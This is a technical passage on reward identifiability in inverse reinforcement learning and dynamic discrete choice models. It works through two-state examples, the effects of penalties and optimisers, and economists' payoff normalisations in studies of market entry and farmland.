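These errors are smaller than B's error, but no amount of data from the original world would reduce them. The analyst could avoid them by replacing "pressed move" with "pressed move in state 1", but the new list would be wrong for an expert who found both buttons equally stiff.

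### No reward in the span fits

Suppose another analyst studies the usual expert using only the feature "pressed move". The expert presses "move" with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. A reward of w for pressing "move" makes the two states equivalent for the agent, so for every w the soft-optimal policy presses "move" equally often in both states, and no weight can reproduce the expert.

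The method returns a unique answer anyway. The expert's discounted count of "move" presses is 15/16 + 3/16 = 9/8. A soft-optimal agent with weight w presses "move" with probability e^w / (1 + e^w) at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 2, so its count is 2e^w / (1 + e^w). The two counts are equal when the probability is 9/16, so w = log(9/7) ≈ 0.25. The rank condition holds, the loss is strictly convex, and the feature expectations match exactly.

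| | Expert | Fitted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "move" in state 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| Probability of "move" in state 2 | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Discounted count of "move" presses | 9/8 | 9/8 |
| Causal entropy | 1.125 | 1.371 |

The feature expectations match at every minimiser even if the model does not describe the expert, so a match is not evidence that it does.

To see what the weight measures, take any θ and compare the best achievable value under the reward Φθ with the value that the expert achieves under it. Both values include the entropy bonus. The best achievable value is V(θ), and the expert's value is θ · f plus its own causal entropy. The gap between them is thus the dual loss minus the expert's causal entropy. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an identity which shows that the same gap equals

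Σₛ ν(s) × KL(expert's choices in s, soft-optimal choices in s)

where ν(s) is the expert's discounted number of visits to s, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy. The expert's causal entropy does not depend on θ. Minimising the dual loss therefore means finding the weights whose soft-optimal policy is closest to the expert's, with each state counted in proportion to how often the expert visits it. In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, in which the sum is the divergence between the two distributions over whole runs.

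For the "pressed move" analyst, state 1 contributes 5/4 × 0.076 and state 2 contributes 3/4 × 0.202, for a total divergence from the expert of 0.246 nats. This equals the difference between the two causal entropies in the table. An agent that chooses between the two buttons at random has a divergence of 0.262 nats, so the fitted weight reduces the divergence by only 6%.

The weight also depends on where the recordings begin. When they begin in state 2, the same expert policy has a discounted "move" count of 5/8, and the fitted weight becomes negative, at log(5/11) ≈ −0.79. The standard errors below come from the usual large-sample formula.

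| Starting state | Fitted probability of "move" | Fitted weight | Standard error with 100 long runs | Divergence from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.246 |
| State 1 three times in four, otherwise state 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.262 |
| State 2 | 5/16 | −0.79 | 0.14 | 0.118 |

With 100 runs from state 1, the analyst would conclude that the expert likes the "move" button, with an estimated weight almost three standard errors above zero. With 100 runs from state 2, the analyst would conclude that the expert dislikes it, with an estimated weight more than five standard errors below zero. If A is right about the expert, the expert neither likes nor dislikes the button. The fitted probability is an average of 3/4 and 1/4, weighted by the discounted time the expert spends in each state, and the weight is the log-odds of that average. An ordinary maximum likelihood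 fit to one very long run gives a fourth answer, log(3/5) ≈ −0.51, because it counts every press equally and the expert presses "move" three times in eight in the long run.

None of this happens to A or B. The expert's policy is soft-optimal for both fitted rewards in every state, so changing the starting state or the weighting of the presses leaves the estimates at 2.197. If an estimated weight changes when the analyst reweights the same behaviour, that is a sign that the span of the features cannot fit the behaviour.

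### What the statistical guarantees promise

The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 does not require the expert to be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. If it is not, the fitted weights approach θ*, the weights that minimise the loss for the expert's exact feature expectation. If the loss has positive curvature at θ* and the number of runs n is large enough, then with high probability the fitted policy's divergence from the expert exceeds the smallest divergence possible in the class by at most an amount of order 1/n. The theorem does not assume that the expert visits every state often enough. It also puts no limit on how large the smallest possible divergence is. For the "pressed move" analyst it is 0.246, and by the large-sample formula the expected extra divergence from having only 100 runs is about 0.002. Collecting more runs can remove only the 0.002. The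 theorem also does not relate θ* to what the expert wants, and the sign of θ* can change with the starting state.

Even without realizability, matching the feature expectation guarantees the expert's expected return under every reward in the span. If the reward depended only on the number of "move" presses, the fitted policy would be as good as the expert. Under A's reward it is worse, because it makes 9/17 ≈ 0.53 discounted visits to state 2, compared with the expert's 0.75.

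Someone who only wants to copy the expert in the same world can instead fit the policy directly, which is called behavioural cloning. In the two-state world, this amounts to counting how often the expert presses each button in each state, which gives 3/4 and 1/4. If computation is not a concern, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a small reward class can explain the expert and the expert's policy is hard to describe directly. They recommend behavioural cloning when a simple family of policies contains the expert's policy and the reward class cannot reproduce it.

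### What recorded behaviour can rule out

An analyst can find that no reward in the span fits by comparing the fitted policy with the recordings state by state. Under the "pressed move" model, about 11 of 20 presses in state 2 would be "move", with a standard deviation of 2.2, but the expert will typically press it about 5 times. A few dozen presses are usually enough to reject the model. An analyst who checks only the total count of "move" presses would never reject it, because the fitting procedure matches that total.

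Such a check reveals less as the number of features grows. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities. If d features pass the rank condition, their weights can reproduce only a d-dimensional family of policies, so a perfect fit requires the expert's policy to satisfy |S|(|A| − 1) − d restrictions. In the two-state world, one feature leaves one restriction and two features leave none. With two features, the analyst of the stiff button was bound to fit the expert perfectly, so the fit was no evidence for the chosen features.

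In a problem as large as the taxi study, real drivers are very unlikely to pass this check exactly, because 22 weights would have to reproduce hundreds of thousands of turning probabilities if most road segments offer a choice. Fitted weights in real applications are therefore almost certainly best approximations. If the remaining divergence is small, some reward in the span nearly explains the behaviour in this world, but if it is large, the weights may be as arbitrary as those for "pressed move".

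Even a divergence of zero does not show that the span of the features contains the expert's reward, because a shaped copy of that reward would fit equally well. A's feature and B's feature restrict the expert's policy in the same way, so any expert who passes A's check also passes B's.

The behavioural model can be wrong too, even when the features are right. Skalse and Abate point out that people's choices differ from the noisy optimisation that standard methods assume, and that people seem to discount the future hyperbolically instead of by a fixed factor per step. A model with this kind of error can still fit the expert's behaviour perfectly. Suppose the expert cares only about being in state 2 and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the analyst assumes 1/2. The expert's odds of heading for state 2 are exp(0.9w), where w is its true weight, so they are the usual 3 to 1 if w is 1.22. The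 analyst uses the correct feature and fits the behaviour perfectly, but reports a weight of 2.197.

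## What if a penalty or the optimiser supplies the uniqueness?

Software that fits the joint model, with the features of both A and B, still returns one pair of weights. The dual loss has a line of minimisers, but most programs add a penalty to the loss or start the search at zero, and either selects one point on the line.

### Squared penalties

The usual penalty is (λ/2)(θ₁² + … + θ_d²), where λ is a small positive number. It curves upwards in every direction and a convex loss never curves downwards, so their sum is strictly convex and has at most one minimiser. A minimiser exists because a convex loss falls no faster than a straight line, and the penalty eventually rises faster than that.

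No finite weight minimises the plain loss for the demonstrator who goes straight to state 2 and stays there. With λ = 0.01 the fitted weight on "in state 2" is 5.6, and with λ = 0.001 it is 9.3. Increasing the weight always lowers the plain loss, so the value at which the fit settles depends on λ.

In the joint model, the loss depends only on the sum θ_A + θ_B. For a given sum, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so the penalised fit always splits the sum evenly:

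| λ | θ_A and θ_B | Heads for state 2, original world | Heads for state 2, swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.737 each | 68% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1.044 each | 74% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 1.093 each | 75% | 25% |
| Limit as λ approaches 0 | log 3 ≈ 1.099 each | 75% | 25% |

The limit is the reward (0, log 3, log 3, 0). From the same data, it gives 25% for the swapped world, whereas A gives 75% and B gives 4%.

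The same happens in any model with flat directions. As λ shrinks, the penalised fit approaches the shortest weight vector among the minimisers of the plain loss. The fit is never longer than that vector, because a longer fit would have a larger penalty and no lower loss.

### Gradient descent from zero

Fitting without a penalty usually gives the same answer. Every policy earns the same expected return from a shaping term, so the gradient, which is the difference between two feature expectations, has no component along a flat direction, and no step moves the weights that way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that, for any weights, the image of the Hessian is likewise exactly the set of directions perpendicular to the flat ones.

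So gradient descent keeps whatever flat component it started with. If it starts at zero, it ends at the shortest minimiser. In the joint model with a step size of 2, both weights go from 0 to 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and so on, converging to 1.099. If it starts at (3, 0), the difference between the weights stays at 3 and it ends at (2.60, −0.40). That reward fits the expert just as well and predicts state 2 with probability 87% in the swapped world.

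The starting point probably also explains a small error in the 2023 gridworld experiment, where the fit with all 36 indicators made slightly wrong predictions once the limits were removed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm learns the cell weights together with a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, which is subtracted from the reward in every cell of the limited rectangle. Raising the multiplier and the weight of each of those cells by 1 leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so this is a flat direction of the combined problem. The weights and multipliers all start at zero and are updated with the same step size, so each takes on part of the limit's effect. In a rectangle of k cells, roughly 1/(k + 1) of that effect should end up in the reward, as negative weights on cells to which the expert was indifferent.

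These results can fail when f comes from raw counts and the transitions are random. For the lucky run with the unreliable "move" button and the four indicators as features, the loss slopes gently down along a direction that leaves the policy unchanged. A squared penalty gives the loss a minimum, but the fitted reward then includes a shaping term with η(2) − η(1) = 4.2 at λ = 0.01, or 42 at λ = 0.001, and has no limit as λ goes to 0. More runs make the slope shallower, so the size of the shaping term depends on the sampling noise divided by λ.

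### Units

The even split between A's and B's features depends on the scale of the features. If the analyst records B's feature as 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the set of possible rewards stays the same, but a given reward needs half as much weight on B's feature, so the squared penalty is smaller. The shortest minimiser then puts 0.439 on A's feature and 0.879 on the doubled feature, which is equivalent to 1.758 on B's original feature.

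A 1-norm penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is even more sensitive to scale. People use it because it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. On the line θ_A + θ_B = 2.197, however, every pair of non-negative weights has the same 1-norm, so the penalty leaves a tie between all the rewards from A's to B's. Any change of scale breaks the tie completely, even a change of 1%. The table shows both penalties in the limit where λ vanishes, with the weights on A's and B's features converted back to the original units:

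| Scaling | Squared penalty | State 2 after the swap | 1-norm penalty | State 2 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's feature doubled | 1.758, 0.439 | 55% | 2.197, 0 | 75% |
| Original units | 1.099, 1.099 | 25% | Tie | 4% to 75% |
| B's feature doubled | 0.439, 1.758 | 8% | 0, 2.197 | 4% |

The choice of optimiser also affects which weights are learned. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. With B's feature doubled, Adam moves both weights equally from zero and stops with each at 0.732. The prediction for the swapped world is then 14%, compared with 8% for plain gradient descent.

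Standardising the features first, by dividing each by its standard deviation, still involves a choice that affects the prediction, because the standard deviation can be taken over run totals or over single presses. The discounted totals of the two features are equal in every run, so standardising by run totals keeps the even split and the prediction of 25%. Over single presses in a long recording, B's feature has twice the variance of A's, so standardising by presses shifts weight towards A's feature and changes the prediction to 41%.

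Using all four (state, button) indicators removes the need to choose between A and B, but it does not help either. Gradient descent from zero then returns the reward (−0.66, 0.22, 0.66, −0.22), which fits the expert perfectly and predicts 34%.

Some methods use a penalty to choose between whole lists of features. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) looks for a reward under which small changes to the expert's policy would not improve its return, rather than using maximum causal entropy. For each candidate list, it adds this measure of fit to a complexity term, then picks the list with the lowest total. For linear rewards, the complexity term grows with the sum of the features' largest values in the data and shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The weights must also be non-negative and sum to 1, because the measure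 of fit cannot determine the scale of the reward.

This approach can reject an overlong list, but it cannot choose between A and B. Both features have a largest absolute value of 1, so their complexity terms are equal. Their measures of fit are also equal, apart from sampling noise, because the features differ by a shaping term. If B's analyst records the feature in units twice as large, so that its values are 1/2 and −1/2, both of B's terms are halved and the approach selects B.

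### Penalties as priors

A squared penalty has a standard Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the analyst's prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². After n runs, the most probable weights minimise the average negative log-likelihood per run plus a squared penalty with λ = 1/(nσ²). A 1-norm penalty corresponds in the same way to a prior with a sharp peak at zero.

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the policy, so along a flat direction it is constant and the posterior has the same shape as the prior. In the joint model with independent standard normal priors, the data eventually determine the sum of the weights, but the difference θ_A − θ_B keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 2 even after a million runs.

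In the swapped world, the odds in favour of state 2 are exp(θ_A − θ_B)/3 for any reward that fits the expert. The posterior median probability of state 2 is 25%, with a range of 7% to 58% one standard deviation either side, and there is a 22% chance that the agent goes to state 2 more often than not. Reporting this spread is much more honest than reporting only the most probable pair of weights. But the spread comes entirely from the prior, so a different prior would give a different spread.

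An analyst can see the same spread more simply, without Bayesian inference, by running gradient descent to convergence many times and drawing the starting weights from a standard normal distribution each time. Gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights, so the fitted weights have the same distribution as the posterior with unlimited data.

### Nearly flat directions

A tiny change to a feature can remove exact flatness. If we add ε times "pressed move" to B's feature, the rank condition holds for any non-zero ε and the weights are unique. With perfect data they are (2.197, 0), which is A's reward, because no other combination of the two features fits the expert exactly.

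But if the analyst adds the same ε times "pressed move" to A's feature and leaves B's alone, the unique answer is (0, 2.197), which is B's reward, however small ε is. The prediction for the swapped world therefore drops from 75% to 4% when the distortion is in A's feature instead of B's, even though the distortion could be as small as a rounding error.

These answers have little support from the data because the loss curves very little along (1, −1), the direction that trades one feature for the other. At the fitted weights, the curvature in that direction is (45/128)ε². For ε = 0.1 this is 0.0035, about a hundredth of the curvature along (1, 1), which is 0.38. By the large-sample formula, 100 long runs give the sum of the weights a standard error of 0.27, as before, but the weight on the altered B feature has a standard error of 1.23. If that weight is one standard error above its true value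 of 0, the model predicts state 2 about 20% of the time in the swapped world, and if it is one standard error below, about 97%. Reducing this weight's standard error to 0.27 would take about 2,100 runs, or more than 200,000 at ε = 0.01.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 guarantee is consistent with errors of this size. It bounds the error in the Hessian norm, so that e · He falls as 1/n, where e is the difference between the fitted and the best weights. An error of 1.23 in each weight gives e · He = 0.57 if it lies along (1, 1) and only 0.005 if it lies along (1, −1), so the bound allows errors about ten times as long in the second, nearly flat direction. The guarantee also applies only once n passes a threshold, which rises at least in inverse proportion to the smallest curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the Hessian norm tracks, up to constant factors, the divergence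 between the fitted policy and the best policy in the class. A small error in this norm therefore means that the fitted policy behaves almost exactly like the best one in the recorded world, though the weights may still be far off.

A penalty that has little effect in directions where the likelihood curves strongly can dominate in directions where it is nearly flat. With ε = 0.1 and unlimited data, the unpenalised fit predicts 75% for the swapped world. A squared penalty with λ = 0.0001 lowers this to about 73%, λ = 0.001 to 57%, and λ = 0.01 to about a third. In the original world, even λ = 0.01 moves the prediction only about one percentage point from the expert's 75%.

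Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. With a step size of 2, the sum of the weights settles within about a dozen steps, but halving the remaining error in the nearly flat direction takes about 200 steps. An analyst who watches the loss would probably stop when it levelled off and report something close to the even split, even though the rank test would still show that the weights are unique.

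### 1-norm against 2-norm in the gridworld

In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how much the choice of norm matters when data are limited. They capped the norm of the weights instead of adding a penalty. A cap relaxes feature matching, so the fit balances higher causal entropy against a smaller remaining gap between the expert's feature expectation and the policy's. The gap is measured by its ordinary length if the cap is on the 2-norm, which is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and by the largest gap in any single feature if the cap is on the 1-norm.

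They used the same grid and expert as before, with a reward of 0.5 in two of the 36 cells, and gave the model an indicator for every cell. Rewards in one class had a 1-norm of at most 1, and those in the other had a 2-norm of at most 1/√2. They fitted rewards from each class to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 recorded runs of 10,000 steps, with and without accounting for the limits on where the expert could go, and repeated everything with ten independent sets of recordings. The policy error was the total difference between the fitted and the expert's action probabilities. The reward error was the distance from the fitted reward to the expert's, ignoring any added constant.

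The policy error fell towards zero as the number of runs grew, although it was large for the fits that ignored the limits. The reward error depended mostly on the norm. The 1-norm class gave rewards much closer to the expert's than the 2-norm class did, whether or not the fit accounted for the limits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to sparsity, since a 1-norm ceiling tends to produce rewards that are zero in most cells, and the expert's reward was zero in 34 of them.

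That explanation is plausible, but the norm bounds also contain information about the expert. The expert's weights have a 1-norm of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a 2-norm of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1/√2, so each bound is exactly as large as the expert's reward requires. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say they chose 1/√2 because the recovered reward always lay on the boundary of the class. An analyst with real demonstrations would not know what bound to set.

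The exact ceiling is more useful with the 1-norm than with the 2-norm. If the two rewarded cells lie outside the limited rectangles, changing the reward inside a rectangle or adding a constant everywhere raises the 1-norm above 1. With unlimited data, the expert's own reward is then the only one in the class that fits. Under the 2-norm, subtracting 1/36 from every cell shortens the weight vector from 0.707 to 0.687, which leaves room to wrongly assign positive or negative reward to the limited cells. The demonstrations cannot rule out this mistake while the limits bind. A 1-norm ceiling of 1.1 would also leave room for it.

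The experiment includes only this expert. If an expert had mild preferences among many cells, its reward would not be sparse, and a method that favours zeros would have no obvious advantage.

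## What do economists' normalisations show about the same choice?

Economists have estimated payoffs from recorded choices since the 1980s, and they too need an extra assumption to get a single answer. In an influential early study, John Rust (1987) looked for the costs that best explained recorded replacements of bus engines. The state is the bus's mileage, and replacing the engine costs money but resets the mileage to zero. Economists call this kind of model a dynamic discrete choice model. Its usual version gives the same action probabilities as maximum causal entropy, so it has the same flat directions. Economists have worked out in detail which predictions depend on the assumption that removes these directions.

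### Random shocks in place of an entropy bonus

Rust's agent does not randomise. At each step, every action carries an extra payoff, called a shock, which the agent sees before choosing and the analyst never sees. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of Q(s, a) and shock. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which puts a shock below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that every action's sum is below x is then the product

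exp(−e^(−x) Σₐ exp Q(s, a)) = exp(−e^(−(x − V(s)))), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The largest sum therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by V(s). If the shocks have mean zero, its mean is exactly the soft value V(s). A similar calculation shows that action a has the largest sum with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the soft-optimal policy. In this model, the entropy bonus of log 2 for two equally good actions is the agent's average gain from seeing both shocks before it chooses.

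*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) sets out this equivalence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) also compares the estimation methods, and shows that Rust's algorithm and MCE IRL use the same policy and, for linear rewards, follow the same gradient. The gradient in that paper averages over the expert's true distribution of runs, so when transitions are random, the match is only approximate with a finite set of recordings.

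### Fixing the payoff of one action

Because the policies are the same, a recorded policy again leaves |S| numbers in the payoffs undetermined. Economists usually credit this result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). The common remedy is to choose one action J and fix its payoff in every state, usually at zero. Economists call this a normalisation, which suggests that it is harmless. Fixing J's payoff seems especially natural when J means doing nothing or staying out of a market.

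The restriction always gives a unique answer when γ is below 1. Suppose a shaping term is zero for action J in every state. Then

η(s) = γ E[η(s′) | s, J] for every s

This forces η to be zero everywhere, by the same argument that gave U its dimension. So the only reward in the shaping subspace U that gives J zero is the zero reward. The rewards that give J zero form a space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), and U has dimension |S|. These add up to the dimension of the whole reward space, so every reward can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a shaping term and a reward that gives J zero.

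So for every policy that gives each action positive probability, exactly one reward fits the policy and gives J a payoff of zero. This corresponds to one indicator feature for each pair of a state and an action other than J, which is the most features that can satisfy the rank condition. The argument fails at γ = 1. In the two-state world, "stay" leads back to the same state, so every shaping term would be zero for "stay" and fixing its payoff would not rule out any of them.

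Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the whole set of fitting payoffs in terms of the payoff of J. In the notation used here, with r_a, π_a and P_a for the rewards, probabilities and transition matrix of action a,

r_a = log π_a + A_a (r_J − log π_J), where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

The analyst can compute everything on the right-hand side from the recordings except r_J. For the two-state expert with J = "stay", A_move has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Setting r_J to zero gives "move" a reward of 2 log 3 in state 1 and −2 log 3 in state 2, which is analyst B's reward. The convention that doing nothing has zero reward therefore produces B's feature, which looked contrived when an analyst had to propose it.

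An analyst could equally well set "move" to zero, or choose a different reference button in each state, since the proof works for that too. The last column shows how often each reward predicts that the agent will be in state 2 after the buttons swap roles:

| Payoff fixed at zero | 1, stay | 1, move | 2, stay | 2, move | State 2 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in both states | 0 | 2.197 | 0 | −2.197 | 4% |
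| "Move" in both states | −0.732 | 0 | 0.732 | 0 | 41% |
| The button that leads to state 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 25% |
| The button that leads to state 2 | −1.099 | 0 | 0 | −1.099 | 25% |

The 0.732 in the second row is (2/3) log 3, and the 41% is 1/(1 + 3^(1/3)). The rewards in the last two rows differ by a constant, so they always give the same choice probabilities.

None of the four gives analyst A's reward. To get it, an economist would have to fix "stay" at 0 in state 1 and at 2.197 in state 2. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any set of restrictions that makes the payoffs unique amounts to fixing the payoff of J in advance.

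### Which predictions survive

In economics, a counterfactual is a prediction about a change that the data do not cover, such as a new tax. Two rewards that fit the same expert differ by a shaping term u. Suppose the change turns each reward r into Hr + g, where H is a matrix and g is a list of known amounts. The two new rewards differ by Hu, so they predict the same behaviour exactly when Hu is a shaping term in the changed world. The choice of normalisation therefore does not affect the counterfactual if and only if H turns every shaping term of the old world into a shaping term of the new one.

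Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove an equivalent matrix condition, along with a version for non-linear changes. It gives these results for changes that economists often study:

| Change | Is the prediction the same under every normalisation? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the payoffs | Yes |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
| Remove an action and leave the other transitions alone | Yes |
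| Multiply the payoffs of one action only | No |
| Change the transitions or the discount factor | Only if U stays the same |
| Give one group of agents another group's payoffs | Only if all actions are included and A_a is the same for both groups |

For changes in transitions, their condition is that the matrices A_a, or equivalently U, stay the same. In the two-state world, swapping the buttons replaces A_move by its inverse, which has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), so the prediction depends on the normalisation.

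The normalisation can matter even when the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the two-state expert receives an extra reward of 1 for every press of "move". Every reward that fits the expert's behaviour then predicts that the agent heads for state 2 with probability 87% from state 1 and 48% from state 2. If the reward for pressing "move" doubles instead, the predictions differ. Under B's reward the probability rises to 90% from both states. Under the reward that gives "move" zero, it stays at 75%, because doubling zero changes nothing. Under A's reward it is 82% from state 1 and 34% from state 2.

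Rust's study has the same problem. He used his estimates to predict how often the operator would replace engines at different replacement costs. To get unique costs, he assumed that the cost of a replacement does not depend on the mileage of the old engine and that operating a new engine costs nothing. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if replacement cost may vary with mileage, the recorded choices do not determine how the operator would respond to a 10% increase in that cost. The normalisation would not matter only if an invertible matrix equalled a matrix with one column of ones and zeros everywhere else, which is impossible because the second matrix is not invertible.

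The convention's appeal probably comes partly from one-off choices, such as which car to buy. In these choices γ is effectively zero, so every shaping term is a function of the state alone and U does not depend on the transitions. An analyst can therefore set one option's reward to zero and still safely predict what happens when the transitions change. When future rewards matter, U depends on the transition probabilities and such predictions are no longer safe.

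### A firm that enters and leaves a market

In the most common application, a firm decides each period whether to operate in a market. It pays an entry cost when it enters and a fixed cost while it operates, and it collects a scrap value when it leaves. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) proved in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* that an analyst cannot separate these three amounts using entry and exit records, even if the analyst knows the firm's operating profits. Most applied studies set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero.

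Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated such a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 and three levels of demand. They estimated its payoffs under each convention, without sampling error, and then predicted the effect of two subsidies. One takes 0.9 off the entry cost and the other takes 10% off, which is the same amount because the true entry cost is 9.

| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
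|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry in weak demand, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The estimated costs are the true ones plus a shaping term. Setting the scrap value to zero subtracts the term whose potential is 10 for a firm in the market and 0 for a firm outside it. This lowers the entry cost by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and raises the fixed cost by 0.5. The estimated entry cost is then −0.5, so cutting it by 10% raises it slightly, and the model predicts less entry. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead adds a term whose potential is 5.5/(1 − 0.95) = 110 for a firm in the market. The estimated entry cost is then 113.5, so a 10% cut takes off 11.35, and the model predicts that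 the firm will enter and leave almost constantly.

Percentage subsidies are not an artificial test. Kalouptsidi and colleagues list published studies of exporters, supermarkets and nursing homes that simulate them.

In Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's example, the transitions change. A retailer must buy land to enter a market and sells the land when it leaves, so both its entry cost and its scrap value rise with the price of land. Suppose the long-run average price of land falls by 10%. At any current price, the firm should then be less willing to enter, because land will probably be cheaper later, and less willing to stay, because its land will probably lose value.

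The model with zero scrap value predicts the reverse. At a land price of 10, its probability of entry rises from 5.3% to 7.3%. Without a resale value, the cost of holding land appears as a fixed cost that rises with the price of land, so cheaper land in future makes operating more attractive. Averaged over land prices, the model predicts a 15.1% chance of entry, but the true figure is 10.4%.

The same problem affects a published study of exporters. The study set the scrap value to zero and simulated a 20% devaluation of the home currency. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki point out that setting the scrap value to zero is harmless here only if it comes entirely from domestic assets, because the value of a foreign subsidiary would change with the exchange rate.

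### Payoffs that are linear in known variables

Some changes in transitions are safe if the analyst knows more about the form of the payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also gave their simulated firm a new demand process with each level of demand equally likely every period. The chance of entry was exactly the same, 87.0%, under the true model and both estimated models.

This is because the firm's entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value do not vary with demand, so the only freedom left in the payoffs is a potential that depends on whether the firm is in the market. The resulting shaping term depends on the firm's own decisions and the discount factor but not on the demand process, so it remains a shaping term when that process changes. In the land example, the scrap value depends on the price of land, and so does the potential that the analyst removes by setting the scrap value to zero.

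They prove a general version for two actions. The state has a part k that the agent's actions affect, such as being in the market, and a part w that they do not, such as demand. The payoff of action a is

θ₀(a, k) + Z(a, w) θ₁(a, k)

where Z is a variable that the analyst observes, such as the market's revenue. If w takes at least three values and a certain matrix built from the expected future values of Z is invertible, the slopes θ₁ are unique. This is a rank condition like the one for MCE IRL, but it covers only some of the weights. The intercepts θ₀ are never unique, and the analyst has to add as many restrictions as k has values.

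Predictions are then the same under every normalisation if the change affects only Z θ₁ or the process for w, but they generally differ if it affects the intercepts or the way actions move k. This result requires the payoffs to have the stated form. For example, if the true scrap value varies with demand but the analyst's model does not allow for this, the prediction for a new demand process can be wrong.

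### Farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalisation on real data. In an earlier model by Paul Scott, American field owners decide each year whether to plant crops, and the payoff depends on how long the field has been out of crops. Scott normalised the model by assuming that this history does not affect the payoff for not planting. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model with this assumption and then without it. For the second estimate, they used resale prices of farmland to measure the value function. These prices can replace the normalisation because each value function corresponds to exactly one reward that fits the observed choices.

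The second set of estimates rejected Scott's zeros. With the zeros, planting costs about $720 an acre after a year of crops and $2,580 after a year without them, which would mean that a year's rest makes land much harder to use. With the resale prices, the figures are about $1,230 and $1,120, so a year's rest lowers the cost slightly. The confidence intervals are wide, and the method assumes that a field's price equals its value to the owner, which is true in a market with many identical buyers.

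Both versions predict that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland with an elasticity of 0.57. The agreement is no surprise, because returns enter through the part of the payoff with a unique slope. The researchers then simulated something like a fertiliser tax, which charges farmers who replant without a break a tenth of the estimated benefit of a year's rest. With Scott's zeros, the model predicts 32% more cropland, and with the resale prices it predicts 16% less. The zeros make the benefit of a rest negative, so the tax becomes a subsidy. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign to this description, but the reported results fit the description.)

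### Is normalising a mistake?

An economist can reply that the true payoffs are not needed when all payoffs that fit the data give the same answer. A normalisation is then only a convenient way to do the calculation, like measuring height from sea level. The results above support this reply for a useful set of policies. If a government offers a subsidy of a known amount, every normalisation predicts the same behaviour and the same gain to the firm. The gain is the same because the shaping term shifts the firm's value equally before and after the subsidy. In the simulation, a firm outside the market in weak demand gained 5.539 in all three models.

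The defence fails when someone reads the normalised numbers as the agent's actual costs, or expresses a policy as a percentage of them. The −0.5 reported for the entry cost in the simulation is correct as the entry cost minus the discounted scrap value, and becomes an error only if the economist treats it as the entry cost alone. Kalouptsidi's earlier work on shipping also casts doubt on zero as the true scrap value, because it found that the scrap values of ships vary dramatically with market conditions.

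For the remaining questions, an economist can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because choice data determine only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest assuming only that the entry cost, the fixed cost and the scrap value are not negative. In the simulated firm, this restricts the entry cost to between 0 and 113.5, so a 10% subsidy is worth between 0 and 11.35. The range is wide, but it excludes the zero-scrap estimates, which predict that a subsidy reduces entry. If the subsidy is instead a known amount of 0.9, the economist gets the right answer whether the scrap value is set to 0 or 1,000.

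## How can one check which part of the answer the data fixed?

The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the algorithms as different principles for selecting one weight vector from an equivalence class. The data fix what all members of that class share. An analyst can compute this part with linear algebra, and a second set of recordings can enlarge it.

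### Fixed combinations of weights

One can compute the null space of the matrix [Φ, E − γP], which is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. The first d entries of each null vector form a flat direction. The data fix a combination of weights a · θ exactly when a is perpendicular to every flat direction, because only then does a · θ stay the same as θ moves along those directions.

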